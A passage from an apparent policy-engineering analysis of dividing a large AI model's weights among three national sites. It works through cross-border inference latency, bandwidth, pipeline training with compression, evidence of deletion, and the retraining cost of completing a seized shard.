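A 2-of-3 rule with an expert cut has a similar weakness at a single site. Whoever seized one site would have two thirds of the experts. That share is between the half and the three quarters that Wang and colleagues kept at random, so the seizer would probably have a poor but usable model at once. Light retraining might then improve it. Jha cut a model to a quarter of its experts, chosen for coding, and recovered about half of the lost coding score in under three hours on one desktop machine. That training used answers from the intact model, which the seizer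 would have only if it had collected them before the seizure. With the cut between layers described earlier, someone who seized a 2-of-3 site would have no running model on the first day, but would have forty trained layers to start from.

Partners could avoid the problem by dividing the model into true secret shares, but these take more space because each share of a weight is at least as large as the weight. Under 6-of-9 with replicated shares, every site would store 56 shares of each weight, or 56 terabytes instead of 444 gigabytes. With Shamir's scheme, each site would store only one share of each weight, or about one terabyte (arithmetic on assumed values). In either case the sites would have to compute on the shares without combining them, which takes much more traffic and time than ordinary multiplication.

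If the partners split raw weights, a small number of sites with a unanimous rule gives the most protection. With three sites that must all cooperate, any two lack 333 gigabytes, about 42 times as much as five sites lack under a 6-of-9 rule. However, any one of the three can stop the service. The nine founders could still vote on whether to deploy the model, but the split would enforce only the agreement of the three host countries. The other six would have to rely on the hosts to respect the vote.

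## Running the model across borders: traffic and delay

Running the model with its weights divided among three sites makes users wait longer for answers. The traffic between the sites fits on lines that companies already lease. The delay is harder to deal with, because a signal takes about a quarter of a second to pass through all three sites and must make that trip for every token the model writes.

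### From prompt to answer

A model processes the tokens of a prompt faster than it generates new ones, because the whole prompt is known at the start and the chips can process its tokens in parallel. In the running example, each site in turn runs the whole prompt through its twenty layers and passes on the activations for all the tokens together. The prompt's activations therefore cross each border only once, whatever its length.

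The model generates its answer one token at a time, because it needs each token to compute the next. Each token therefore requires a separate trip around the three sites.

Each site keeps the KV cache (the stored results from earlier tokens) for its own layers, so the cache never crosses a border. In *PipeAxes*, a design for serving models over slow networks, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) calculated that the full caches of three open Qwen3 models take up 96 to 256 kilobytes per token. Moving the cache for a 32,000-token prompt over a 250-megabit-per-second line would take 103 to 275 seconds. *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models* (2025) notes that with the cache in place, the sites exchange only a few kilobytes per generation step.

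### How much traffic crosses each border

If the activations for one token are 8,192 numbers of two bytes each, they take up about 16 kilobytes. A service that processes 100,000 tokens per second would then send about 13 gigabits per second from America to Europe, and the same from Europe to Japan. The line from Japan back to America would carry only the chosen tokens, at a few bytes each.

Network operators commonly lease out single wavelengths of 100 gigabits per second on submarine cables, and the newest transatlantic cables carry a few hundred terabits per second in total. A service of this size, producing 100,000 tokens per second, would need about an eighth of one wavelength, but it would need many servers. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) lists about 3,700 tokens per second for a server with eight H100 chips running Llama 3.1 405B, an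 open model from Meta, on short texts. At that rate, the service would need 27 servers. With prompts of 20,000 tokens, the rate falls to 370 and the service would need 270 servers.

Three things could raise the traffic:

- Prompts count as well as answers. A coding session that starts with 30,000 tokens sends about 490 megabytes over each border before the model writes anything, so a thousand new sessions per minute would need about 66 gigabits per second. Sessions often start with the same instructions, and the sites can reuse the cache for those.
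- Software may send more than it needs to. Guo and colleagues found that vLLM sends two lists of numbers per token, which the next layer simply adds together. Adding them before sending halves the traffic and loses nothing.
- The service may be very large. At the Rubin rate given earlier, 100,000 chips would produce 129 million tokens per second, which needs about 17 terabits per second at each border. The partners would then be leasing a noticeable share of a cable.

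Compression reduces all of these. Guo and colleagues mix the numbers in groups of 64, which spreads any extreme value over its whole group, and then store each number in four bits. For the assumed model, this would cut traffic from 13 to about 3.5 gigabits per second. Accuracy barely changed in their tests on an 8-billion-weight model, where the general-knowledge score rose from 75.0% to 75.1% and the mathematics score fell from 90.3% to 89.8%.

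BloomBee, the system Chen, Yang and colleagues present in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (2026), compresses activations without rounding them, because rounding changes the numbers that later layers receive. It separates the two bytes of each number, since the first bytes resemble one another and so compress well. Without any loss, this shrank the activations of a 13-billion-weight model by 54%, but those of a 30-billion-weight model by only a quarter.

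Morphing, or repeatedly changing the shards so that copies made at different times do not fit together, would add little traffic. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) measured 0.1% more bandwidth and 3% more delay when the shards changed every 30 seconds, on models of up to about a billion weights.

None of this makes a single conversation noticeably faster on a good link, because 16 kilobytes take only about 13 microseconds to send at 10 gigabits per second but tens of thousands of microseconds to travel through an undersea cable.

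### How long each token takes

Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second. The circuit from Washington to London to Tokyo and back is about 26,400 kilometres along the shortest paths, so a signal needs at least 132 milliseconds to complete it. At one token per circuit, no network could deliver more than about 7.6 tokens per second to one conversation.

Cables do not follow the shortest paths, and equipment along the way adds delay. The calculations below assume round-trip times (the time a signal takes to reach another site and return) of 80 milliseconds between the eastern United States and western Europe, 220 between western Europe and Japan, and 160 between Japan and the eastern United States. These are roughly what commercial networks achieve. One circuit of the three sites uses each connection in one direction only, so it takes half the sum of the round-trip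 times, or 230 milliseconds. This result doesn't depend much on the long route across Asia, because sending the European site's activations to Japan through the United States would take 120 milliseconds instead of 110.

The table also includes a transatlantic pair, in which one site runs the first half of the model and the other runs the second half. Another setup has three sites close together in Europe, with an assumed circuit time of 15 milliseconds. In the last two rows, each site holds a slice of every layer.

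| Arrangement | Network delay per token | Most tokens per second | Delay over 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks of layers in London, Amsterdam and Frankfurt | 15 ms | 67 | 25 minutes |
| Blocks of layers in the eastern US and western Europe | 80 ms | 12.5 | 2.2 hours |
| Blocks of layers in the eastern US, western Europe and Japan | 230 ms | 4.3 | 6.4 hours |
| Every layer sliced across the Atlantic | 4.8 s | 0.2 | 5.6 days |
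| Every layer sliced across all three sites | 13.2 s | 0.08 | 15 days |

A single site that writes 100 tokens per second would finish the 100,000 tokens in about 17 minutes.

These rates are upper limits, because the chips also need time to calculate. If one pass through the assumed model took 20 milliseconds, the pair would reach 10 tokens per second and the three-site circuit 4. Cunningham (2026), in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, timed each part of the process over a real internet link with a delay close to the transatlantic one. He ran the first and last two layers of a 7-billion-weight model on his own machine and the rest on a rented one. Each token took 120 milliseconds, including 77 for the network, which gave 8.3 tokens per second. He estimates six to seven for a model of 70 billion weights. The assumed model uses 50 billion weights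 per token, so a transatlantic pair might run at a similar speed.

The network's route can matter more than the distance. Cunningham rented machines in Texas from two companies. One gave him a direct connection with a round trip of 80 to 100 milliseconds. The other routed everything through relay servers in Virginia, which raised the round trip to between 200 and 400 milliseconds and cut the speed to 1.2 tokens per second. Lost packets also slow the model. When Guo and colleagues simulated 0.3% packet loss on a 250-megabit line, output fell from 189 to 42 tokens per second, and spreading the traffic over several connections raised it only to 90. Partners with their own leased lines would control the route and should lose fewer packets than on the public internet.

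### Why the cut has to run between layers

Slicing every layer fails because the sites must exchange data too many times. The minimum given earlier was one exchange per layer, but engineers normally slice both halves of a layer, the half that mixes in earlier tokens and the half that contains the neurons or experts. Each layer then needs two exchanges, or 120 per token. If both sites send at the same moment, an exchange across the Atlantic takes 40 milliseconds, and 120 take 4.8 seconds. With Japan included, every exchange waits for the slowest connection. Guo and colleagues count a full round trip for each exchange, which would double these figures. For models of 36 to 64 layers, they calculate a delay of 2.2 to 3.8 seconds per token with a round trip of only 30 milliseconds.

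More bandwidth would not help. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) analyzes this kind of slicing on a network with unlimited bandwidth and finds that the delay of the exchanges still stops extra chips from making the model faster. That analysis concerns chips connected far more closely than sites on different continents.

Dividing the experts among sites has nearly the same problem. If each site has its own copy of the weights outside the experts, one exchange per layer is enough, but that still takes 2.4 seconds per token across the Atlantic and 6.6 seconds with a site in Japan (calculated from assumed values). Splitting the model between layers, which the last section favoured for security, is also the only one of the three methods fast enough to use over these distances.

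This counts against rules such as 6-of-9, which need 126 equal parts of about half a layer each. Since no five sites hold the whole model, each token would have to visit at least six. A 2-of-3 rule makes the service faster but weakens the protection. In the layout described earlier, Europe holds layers 1 to 20 and America holds layers 21 to 60 (along with other parts), so the two can run the model without Japan at up to 12.5 tokens per second. They would need Japan only if Europe or America failed or refused.

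Moving the sites closer together helps far more than any change to the software. Britain, the Netherlands and Germany are all founders in MacAskill's plan, and a model divided among them could generate text quickly enough for almost any use. But this would leave out the United States, which would supply half of the plan's compute, and sites in neighbouring countries are more likely to face the same war or political pressure.

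### Guessing several tokens per trip

If the sites can't be moved, the model can try to write more than one token per trip. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model that fits at the American site guesses the next several tokens. The full model then checks them all in one pass, because it can process known tokens side by side, as it does with a prompt. It keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects and replaces that one with the right token. The answer is the same one the full model would have written alone. Cunningham tested this for a related method, with the model always choosing its most likely token, and got identical tokens on all four test prompts with both of his models.

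The gain depends on how good the guesses are. *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026) reports tests of a model split across several ordinary PCs. With a delay of 50 milliseconds per hop, the model generated 4.8 tokens per second without guessing, close to the ceiling for the three-site example, and 16.0 with ten guesses at a time. At 100 milliseconds per hop, guessing raised the speed from 2.8 to 11.3 tokens per second. The model accepted 84% of the guesses when the small model made two at a time and only 59% when it made seven, but making more guesses at a time was still worthwhile on a slow network. On a local network, where there is little delay to save, guessing raised the speed to at most 1.4 times normal.

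Cunningham gained much less. His method takes its guesses from word sequences that the large model produced as a by-product of its own calculations, rather than from a small model. On average it kept 1.2 tokens per trip, which raised the speed from 8.3 to at most 9.3 tokens per second. It kept about 1.5 tokens per trip on code, which is repetitive, but barely more than one on creative writing. For some kinds of text, the extra work made the system slightly slower.

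Guessing also increases traffic, because the activations for wrong guesses cross the borders too. Chen and colleagues worked out when it pays. If we leave out the time for calculation, their condition becomes

B × (N − a) × D / S < (a − 1) × t

where B is the number of conversations sent together, N the number of guessed tokens sent for each, a the average number of tokens kept, D the size of one token's activations, S the speed of the line and t the delay of one crossing. The left side is the time the line spends on guesses that the model rejects, and the right side is the waiting time that the accepted ones save. Suppose that a thousand conversations travel together, each with eight guesses of which three survive, and a crossing takes 40 milliseconds. Guessing then pays on any line faster than about 8 gigabits per second (arithmetic on assumed values). A leased wavelength is much faster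 than that, but a home connection isn't. In Chen and colleagues' tests with 32 conversations at once, guessing raised total output from 104 to 117 tokens per second at 45 gigabits per second, and lowered it from 95 to 75 at 250 megabits. BloomBee turns guessing off when the line is too slow.

If guessing tripled the speed of the assumed model, the three-site circuit would write about 12 tokens per second and finish the 100,000-token task in a little over two hours. A threefold speedup is probably a fair expectation for code but too high for less predictable text.

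### Serving many conversations at once

Chips don't have to sit idle during a 230-millisecond delay. While one conversation's activations cross the Pacific, each site can work on thousands of other conversations. With enough conversations in progress, total output can approach that of a single data centre, though each user still gets only about four tokens per second.

Slower generation requires more memory. A service that produces 100,000 tokens per second has 2,000 conversations open if each receives 50 tokens per second. If each receives four, the service needs 25,000 open to produce the same total, and the chips have to keep each conversation's cache in memory about twelve times as long (calculated from assumed values). Chen and colleagues eased the shortage by moving part of the cache into the host computer's ordinary memory. On a 20-megabit-per-second line, this let them process 128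 conversations together instead of 32 and raised total output by 14%.

Long prompts also cause delays, because a site that is processing one user's 60,000 tokens can't generate text for anyone else until it finishes. The usual remedy is to process the prompt in short pieces, but in a mixture-of-experts model the chips have to go through nearly all the experts again for each piece. In one test by Guo and colleagues, processing a prompt in pieces of 128 tokens took almost seven times as long as in pieces of 4,096. Their design processes a large piece a few layers at a time and generates a token for waiting conversations in between. It also splits large transfers so that short messages don't have to wait for them to finish. On a busy 250-megabit line with a simulated round trip of 30 milliseconds, nearly all short requests got their first token within 5.8 seconds, compared with 22.3 seconds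 under an earlier method.

### Systems that have run over long distances

The first well-known system of this kind was Petals, described in *Petals* (2022). Volunteers each contributed a graphics card that held a block of consecutive layers, and a user's computer looked for the fastest chain of volunteers that covered the whole model. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) measured its speed running Llama 2, a model with 70 billion weights, on three servers. The system generated 2.3 tokens per second with a bandwidth of either one gigabit or 100 megabits per second, but raising the round-trip time from under 5 to 100 milliseconds cut the speed to 1.6 tokens per second. The Petals project page lists speeds of up to six tokens per second for the same model and up to four for Falcon, which has 180 billion weights.

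Borzunov and colleagues also ran BLOOM, with 176 billion weights, at 0.8 tokens per second on 14 small servers spread across Europe and North America. This was over four times the theoretical maximum for a single machine loading the layers one after another from ordinary memory, the alternative for people without a data centre. A government partnership would have good chips at every site, so it would compare a split model with a complete one running in a single building, and by that standard the split model is slow.

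Volunteers drop out without warning, and when a server disconnects, its part of the cache is lost. In Petals, the user's computer keeps everything it has sent to each block, so that a replacement server can rebuild the cache. In a test on a smaller model with answers of 1,024 tokens, where one transfer in a thousand failed, this method generated 7.8 tokens per second, compared with 0.5 when starting again after each failure. Sites under a unanimous rule have no replacement for a partner that leaves, but a site could use the same method to recover when one of its own servers breaks.

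Later systems have made better use of the network. The table gives the speed that one conversation gets.

| System | Model | Network | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borzunov and colleagues (2023) | BLOOM, 176 billion weights | 14 servers in Europe and North America | 0.8 |
| Cunningham (2026) | Mistral NeMo, 12 billion | Internet link, 79 ms round trip | 8.0, or 8.7 with guessing |
| Chen and colleagues (2026) | LLaMA, 30 billion | California, New Jersey and Canada | About 3.4, with 32 conversations at once |
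| Guo and colleagues (2026) | Qwen3, 30 billion, with experts | Four stages, simulated 30 ms round trip | About 12 or more for 95% of requests |

Chen and colleagues' system generated a total of 108 tokens per second for a batch of 32 conversations, 21% more than Petals on the same machines. Most of the gain came from splitting the batch in two so that each site could compute on one half while sending the other.

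None of these tests used a model with close to a trillion weights, and most ran on gaming cards over ordinary internet connections. A partnership with leased lines and data-centre chips would remove most of the bandwidth problem and some of the calculating time. It would not remove the delay between continents, which was already the largest part of the time per token in Cunningham's measurements.

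### Which uses can wait

Splitting the model across countries barely slows jobs that read a lot of text and write little. If the model reads a 30,000-token contract and answers with a five-token verdict, the network adds a little over a second. Other examples are sorting intercepted messages, grading exams and checking documents against a rule. The delay also matters little for overnight work made up of many separate pieces. Chen and colleagues designed BloomBee for such jobs and give batch processing of large document collections and automated report writing as examples.

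The delay is tolerable for chat. Four tokens per second is a little slower than most people read, and splitting the model between just two sites across the Atlantic, or correctly guessing some tokens in advance, would produce text faster than people read. The delay is worse when the model reasons at length before it replies. At four tokens per second, 2,000 tokens of reasoning take over eight minutes, compared with 20 seconds at a single site that generates 100 tokens per second.

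The delay most affects agents that work alone for long stretches, since each step depends on the one before. Most of it comes from the tokens that the model writes between tool calls. Reading a tool's results takes only one trip between sites, so 300 tool calls add just over a minute. Splitting the task among many agents helps when the parts are independent, but a long proof or the search for one difficult bug often has to go step by step.

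The delay could make the arrangement unstable. The partners' engineers would know that the same weights would run more than ten times as fast in one building. Someone defending a power grid against an ongoing intrusion would have good reason to ask for that speed, and a rival with a similar model on a single site would have it all the time. Partners could decide in advance to keep a weaker, complete model at each site for urgent work and use the split model only for jobs that can wait. Without a plan like this, the first emergency would put them under pressure to assemble the full weights in one place, and they could not be sure of splitting them again afterward.

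## Training a model that no site ever holds whole

If the partners train the model in one data centre and divide the weights afterwards, staff at that site will have had months to copy the full set. Dividing the weights protects nothing if the site kept a copy, so the other partners need some evidence that it did not.

### Evidence of deletion

The host can invite inspectors to watch its technicians wipe or shred the drives. The inspectors then know that those drives are empty, but not whether there were other drives. Sending a copy of the assumed model over a 100-gigabit line would take 80 seconds (calculated from assumed values). Training also produces many copies, because engineers regularly save the weights in case the machines crash. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe a public training run whose software saved the weights every 500 steps, or about 120 times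 in all.

The host could instead keep every saved file encrypted and destroy the key in front of witnesses. That would make the files unreadable, but the chips worked on readable weights throughout training, and the host could have copied those. Chips with trusted execution environments could produce a signed record that they ran only an approved program that never writes out readable weights. This is probably the best technical evidence a host could offer, but it depends on chip protections that have had little independent testing, and the host has months alone with the hardware to try to defeat them.

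Inspectors who monitored the network lines and everything leaving the building from the first day of training could offer better evidence that no copy of the model had left. This monitoring can't be done afterwards, so partners who wanted to start from a company's existing model would have to take the company's word that no other copy exists.

The partners could also try to make a hidden copy less valuable by splitting the model early and continuing to train it together. The copy would then fall behind, but its holder could improve it alone at a fraction of the original training cost. Morphing doesn't help either, because the parts of a complete copy all date from the same moment and fit together. The partners can avoid the problem only by training the model in pieces from the beginning.

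### Why the usual methods put a full copy at every site

Companies already train models across several data centres, mainly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, give OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples. The usual approach is data parallelism, in which every site has a complete copy of the model and trains it on different text. The sites regularly exchange updates so that the copies stay alike.

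The best-known version for slow networks is DiLoCo, which Google researchers published in 2023. Each copy of the model trains alone for a set number of steps, then the sites average the changes their copies have made (Rahman 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). Later versions send the update in portions while training continues, or keep going when a site is late.

These methods greatly reduce traffic. Kryś and colleagues report that the sites can often exchange updates 500 times less intensively, and that the machines in one run, INTELLECT-1, exchanged them only once every 38 minutes. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* gives a hundredfold reduction for a version that also stores the updates in four bits. If three sites trained the assumed model this way and exchanged one byte per weight every 38 minutes, each would send about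 3.5 gigabits per second even without compression (calculated from assumed values). The largest published DiLoCo run that Rahman knew of trained a model with 72.7 billion weights.

DiLoCo is a poor fit for partners who fear a seizure, though, because every host would have an almost finished model for weeks and a finished one at the end. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence*, rejects such methods because a single dishonest participant could take the whole model.

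Another family of methods, called fully sharded data parallelism, stores only part of each layer on each machine. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) notes that all the machines holding a layer must then exchange data with one another, which is the main reason large clusters need links approaching a terabyte per second. These methods also wouldn't protect the weights, because each machine collects a layer's full weights just before using them, so the whole model would pass through every site.

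### Activations forward, gradients back

The partners can instead train the model with the same cut that they would use to run it, with twenty consecutive layers at each site. Training needs gradients, which give, for each weight or activation, how much the model's error would change if that number changed slightly. One round of training works like this:

1. The American site runs a batch of text through its layers and sends the activations to Europe. The European site runs them through its own layers and sends the result to Japan.
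2. The Japanese site finishes the calculation, compares the model's predictions with the tokens that actually came next, and calculates the error.
3. Japan then works backwards through its layers. It calculates the gradients for its own weights, which it keeps, and the gradients for the activations it received, which it sends to Europe.
4. Europe uses those to do the same for its layers, and sends gradients on to America.
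5. Each site adjusts its own weights.

Before the first round, each site fills its own layers with random numbers, so no site has a complete set of weights even at the start. Neither weights nor their gradients cross a border during training. A site can hold many copies of its own twenty layers and average them over its fast internal network. Long and colleagues found that morphing added 1.6% to training time.

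The delay between continents matters less in training than in generating text. The sites already have the whole training text, so they can process all its tokens together, and each batch makes one trip out and back no matter how many tokens it contains. That trip takes about 300 milliseconds with the round-trip times assumed earlier.

The sites can work on other batches while they wait, but they have to finish a round before they update their weights. Each update could therefore leave them idle for up to 300 milliseconds, and the total delay depends on how often they update. The run that Avraham and colleagues describe updated its weights after every 8.4 million tokens. If the partners processed four million tokens per second, a round of that size would take about two seconds and the wait would add roughly 15%. At a hundred million tokens per second, they would spend most of their time waiting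 unless they used much larger rounds (calculated from assumed values). They could also avoid the wait by accepting slightly outdated gradients. Pluralis, the company that developed morphing, says that correcting for this lets fully asynchronous pipeline training outperform synchronous training.

### How much traffic training needs

Suppose the partners train the assumed model at 4 × 10^19 operations per second. The standard estimate is six operations per active weight per token, so each token takes 3 × 10^11 operations and the sites process about 130 million tokens per second. For each token, 16 kilobytes of activations cross each border going forward and 16 kilobytes of gradients cross coming back. These assumed values give about 35 terabits per second per border, half in each direction, which would take 175 wavelengths of 100 gigabits per second and a sizeable share of a new transatlantic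 cable. Compressing the traffic a hundredfold would reduce it to 350 gigabits per second, which fits on two wavelengths.

A run this fast would need about 40,000 H100s at their full rated speed, or 100,000 at a more realistic 40% of it. The model would train on 30 trillion tokens in under three days, and Rahman notes that a corpus of tens of trillions of unique tokens is larger than any that developers have collected from the open web. If the partners spread the same 30 trillion tokens over three months, they would need only about one terabit per second at each border before compression, and 10 gigabits per second after it.

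Larger models are easier to train this way relative to their size. Avraham and colleagues point out that doubling a model's width doubles the activations per token but quadruples the computation, so the chips do twice as much computation for each number they send. The assumed model would therefore do about three times as much computation per number sent as their 8.6-billion-weight model.

### Compressing by a factor of a hundred

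Compression methods used when running a model work less well in training, because errors in the activations and gradients build up from layer to layer. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan et al., 2025) avoids these errors by designing the model so that less data has to be sent between sites.

Each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers that passes through the whole model, 8,192 of them in the running example. Normally a layer can change this list in any direction. Ramasinghe and colleagues restrict all layers to the same few directions. Everything the layers have added can then be described with one number per direction, so 82 shared directions would give a hundredfold saving. If U is the matrix whose columns are those directions, and x is the running list without its starting values, the sender transmits xU and the receiver multiplies it by the transpose of U to recover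 x exactly:

x = (xU)Uᵀ

The starting values represent the token itself and don't fit into the few shared directions, so the sender subtracts them and the receiver adds them back from a table that every site stores. Gradients can use the same 82 numbers on the way back. The part of a gradient outside the shared directions would not have changed the earlier layers, so leaving it out loses nothing.

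The receiver must know the tokens to look up the starting values, so every site has to see the text. That may not matter for training data. But if the partners kept this compression after the model went into service, the European site could read users' prompts, which it could not do directly under the plain split.

Ramasinghe and colleagues report that restricting the layers hardly makes the model worse. They found that the relevant weights in an ordinary 2-billion-weight model drifted towards a few directions even without the restriction. They also trained an 8-billion-weight model with its layers spread over four regions of the world, and it learned as well as versions trained over data-centre links. A trillion-weight mixture-of-experts model is very different, and the partners would have to build in the restriction before training began, so they would want to test it on smaller models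 first.

### Node0 and its successors

Pluralis, where Ramasinghe and colleagues work, has tested the method in public training runs that anyone with a suitable graphics card could join. The first, Node0, took place in September 2025. Pluralis says it trained a model of 7.5 billion weights over the internet on more than 1,700 consumer-grade chips. The run covered only 36.6 billion tokens, according to Pluralis' *What is Agora?*. Its main bottleneck was that the copies of each pipeline stage sat on different volunteers' machines and had to exchange gradients before every update. Three national sites would avoid this problem, because each would keep all copies of its stage in one building.

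The next run, Pluralis-8B, lasted 40 days in May and June 2026. Its software split the 8.6-billion-weight model into seven stages, compressed the traffic between them a hundredfold, and averaged the copies of each stage in the background so that no machine had to wait. Volunteers needed a download speed of at least 200 megabits per second and a network delay of no more than 80 milliseconds. Together, the 330 volunteer machines and Pluralis's own machines processed 500 billion tokens at about 170,000 per second.

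Avraham and colleagues compare Pluralis-8B with a similar model trained on H100s in one data centre. For the same rated computing power, Pluralis-8B processed 63% as many tokens. Bandwidth above the minimum made no difference to how much work a volunteer's machine did. Machines with the longest delays did about 40% less work than those with the shortest, though they also tended to have weaker chips. The slowdown would probably be smaller between well-equipped sites, although the delay between Europe and Japan is almost three times the limit Pluralis set.

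The model's error stayed slightly above that of a centralised run, but Pluralis trained the centralised model with the same compression and stopped it after 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. The comparison therefore measures the effect of unreliable machines and slow links, but not whether compression made the model worse.

Pluralis had the whole model throughout training, although Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever possesses the full weights. Their claim is true of the volunteers, but Pluralis ran the first and last stages entirely on its own machines, had four machines in each of the other five, and kept the saved copies of every stage in cloud storage. A partnership of governments would have to do without such an operator, with each site saving only its own layers and no shared backup. If one site lost its layers, the partners would have to retrain them.

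Pluralis has since changed a part of the design that would matter to governments. In Pluralis-8B, activations passed between stages through coordinating machines, but in a 13-billion-weight run in September 2026 the stages sent them directly to one another. In *Orion-100B*, the start-up Macrocosmos announces distributed pretraining at the scale of a hundred billion weights, which would be a big step up if independent tests confirm it. The company says that in June 2025 most of the field thought pipeline training over ordinary internet connections was impossible or hopelessly inefficient.

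### What the partners would pay for distance

In a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rahman estimates what it would cost a developer to hide from regulators by training across many small sites, none with more computing power than 16 H100s. For a run of 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, he estimates that the hardware would cost $13 million if the sites had one-gigabit connections, and $31 million, about three times the cost of a centralised run, if they had 100-megabit connections. At 10 megabits, his estimate rises to $2.8 billion.

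Governments with a few large sites and leased lines would be in a much better position. In most of the runs Rahman models, the biggest loss comes from averaging many copies of the model that have drifted apart. Partners who split one model would avoid that loss, but they would lose some efficiency by compressing activations. Under cautious assumptions, Rahman estimates that a model cut into eight stages gets only 56% of the benefit of its computation. If each border reduces the benefit by the same share, the two borders in the running example would reduce it by about 15% (calculated from his figure). His estimates rest on experiments with models of at most 16 billion weights, and he calls the pipeline figures particularly uncertain.

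A larger inefficiency comes from differences in the partners' computing power. Every token has to pass through every stage, so the slowest stage limits the speed of the whole run. Suppose the American site has half of the project's chips, as in MacAskill's plan, and Europe and Japan have a quarter each. If each trains a third of the layers, the American site is idle half of the time, and the project uses only three quarters of its computing power. Using all of it would speed up the run, but the partners would have to give the American site 30 of the 60 layers, and with them half of the weights instead of a third (arithmetic on assumed values).

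The real imbalance between Europe and the United States is greater. In *Pooling Europe's compute*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) estimate that Europe had about 123,000 H100-equivalents of working capacity at the beginning of 2026, and the United States roughly 1.4 million. By 2030, they expect Europe to have about 3.2 million and the United States at least 19.4 million. Training across several sites adds no chips, but they conclude that it would let Europe combine clusters that are individually too small to train the most advanced models. It also makes power easier to get, because utilities are more willing to supply several smaller sites than a single enormous one, and it lets more countries share the benefits of hosting.

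RAND's argument is about pooling chips, and most methods of doing so put the full weights in every participating country. A partnership that also wanted to divide the weights would have fewer proven techniques to choose from. Even for training across sites in general, *Access is Not Safety*, a post by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey that argues for a partnership of mid-sized countries, concedes that nobody has yet shown the newer techniques working at the scale of the largest models.

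### Later training

The partners will have to keep training together after the model is finished, because they will want to teach it new facts, correct bad behaviour and improve its skills, and each of these changes the weights at all three sites. Any site could block an update by refusing to take part. This protects the partners against changes they haven't agreed to, but it could also delay an urgent repair.

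Fine-tuning, which means further training on chosen examples, would be fairly easy because it works the same way as the original training but uses far less text. Fine-tuning on ten billion tokens would take under four hours over one 100-gigabit wavelength without compression (calculated from assumed values).

Reinforcement learning is harder, because the model first has to produce the attempts that it learns from. Rahman and Kryś and colleagues both consider this kind of training easier to distribute than the original run, since the places where the model makes its attempts need little contact with the place where it learns. In a July 2026 example from Pluralis, fourteen Macs produced the attempts and one data-centre chip trained the model on them, raising the success rate on a search task from 29% to 63%. Kryś and colleagues caution that INTELLECT-2, from an earlier distributed project,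 seems to perform worse than the model it started from, though they can't tell whether the distributed training is the cause.

This division of labour works well when each site that produces attempts can run the model by itself. Under a split, the sites have to write every attempt together, at the speed of the three-site circuit. If the model needed 200 consecutive rounds of 100,000-token attempts, the writing alone would take 53 days, compared with a little over two at a single site (calculated from assumed values). A transatlantic pair would need about 18 days. The partners could shorten this by starting new attempts before the model had finished learning from the old ones, but some new attempts would then come from an outdated version.

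Reinforcement learning has become an important way to improve models, and a rival with its weights in one building could run many more rounds of it in the same time. With every new version of the model, the partners would therefore have the same reason to bring the weights together as they would in an emergency. If they did so even once, they would again have to ask the host to prove that it had kept no copy.

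## Rebuilding the missing part by training

If no site has ever held the whole model, a government that seizes one shard has to train replacements for the missing layers. Martic and colleagues called this task model completion. They asked how much training someone with all the training data but only some of the trained weights would need to recover the model's original performance.

### Measuring the cost

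Completion cost is a ratio. It divides the training steps needed to complete the model by the steps that the original training took to reach the same performance. A seizing party would use the quickest method it knows, so the definition takes the lowest ratio over all retraining methods:

h(α) = min over T′ of E[ C_T′(ℓ_α) / C_T(ℓ_α) ]

T is the original training and T′ a retraining method. C is the number of steps until the model's error falls to the threshold ℓ_α, and E is the average over repeated runs. The threshold depends on how much of the performance the seizing party wants back:

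ℓ_α = α × ℓ_best + (1 − α) × ℓ_untrained

With α = 1 the model must fully recover, and with α = 0.8 it must regain 80% of the improvement from training. Suppose an image classifier mislabels every picture before training and 25% of them afterwards. At α = 0.8 the threshold is an error rate of 40%, because 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 100 = 40.

The computation needed to rebuild the missing part can't exceed that of the original training, a ratio of 1, because anyone can throw their shard away and repeat that training. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* in effect sets this maximum as the goal for jointly trained models, since it aims to make extracting a usable copy take more computation than training from scratch. Long and colleagues use a similar ratio but add the computation an attacker contributes while taking part in the project. A partner government would contribute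 that computation anyway, so only the extra training would deter it.

Each threshold has its own baseline. A retraining figure of 5% at α = 0.8 means 5% of the steps the original run took to reach that lower level, which is less than 5% of the whole run.

A partly recovered language model can meet a high threshold and still be poor. An untrained model that chooses among 100,000 tokens has a loss (the usual measure of error in predicting text) of about 11.5. If training lowers the loss to 2, the threshold at α = 0.9 is 2.95. At a loss of 2, the model is about as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among seven equally likely ones, and at 2.95, among nineteen. These figures are arithmetic on assumed values. So even if an image classifier can be partly recovered with little training, it doesn't follow that a seizing party could get a useful language model with little training.

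### The 2018 experiments

Martic and colleagues trained five networks, replaced one layer or block of layers with random numbers, and counted the training steps until performance came back. AlexNet and ResNet50 sort photographs into categories. The other three learn by trial and error. A3C and Rainbow play Atari games, and IMPALA plays the levels of DeepMind Lab, a simulated environment.

The table gives the completion cost when the researchers retrained all the weights together, usually the quickest method they tried. Each range covers the different layers they reset, one at a time.

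| Network | Full recovery (α = 1) | α = 0.8 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 39–44% | 8–22% | 6–18% |
| ResNet50 | 34–36% | 2–10% | 2–9% |
| A3C | 11–92% | 5–100% | 7–100% |
| Rainbow, old experience deleted | 70–71% | 59–66% | 49–58% |
| Rainbow, old experience kept | 39–52% | 26–35% | 25–34% |
| IMPALA | 39–51% | not given | 28–62% |

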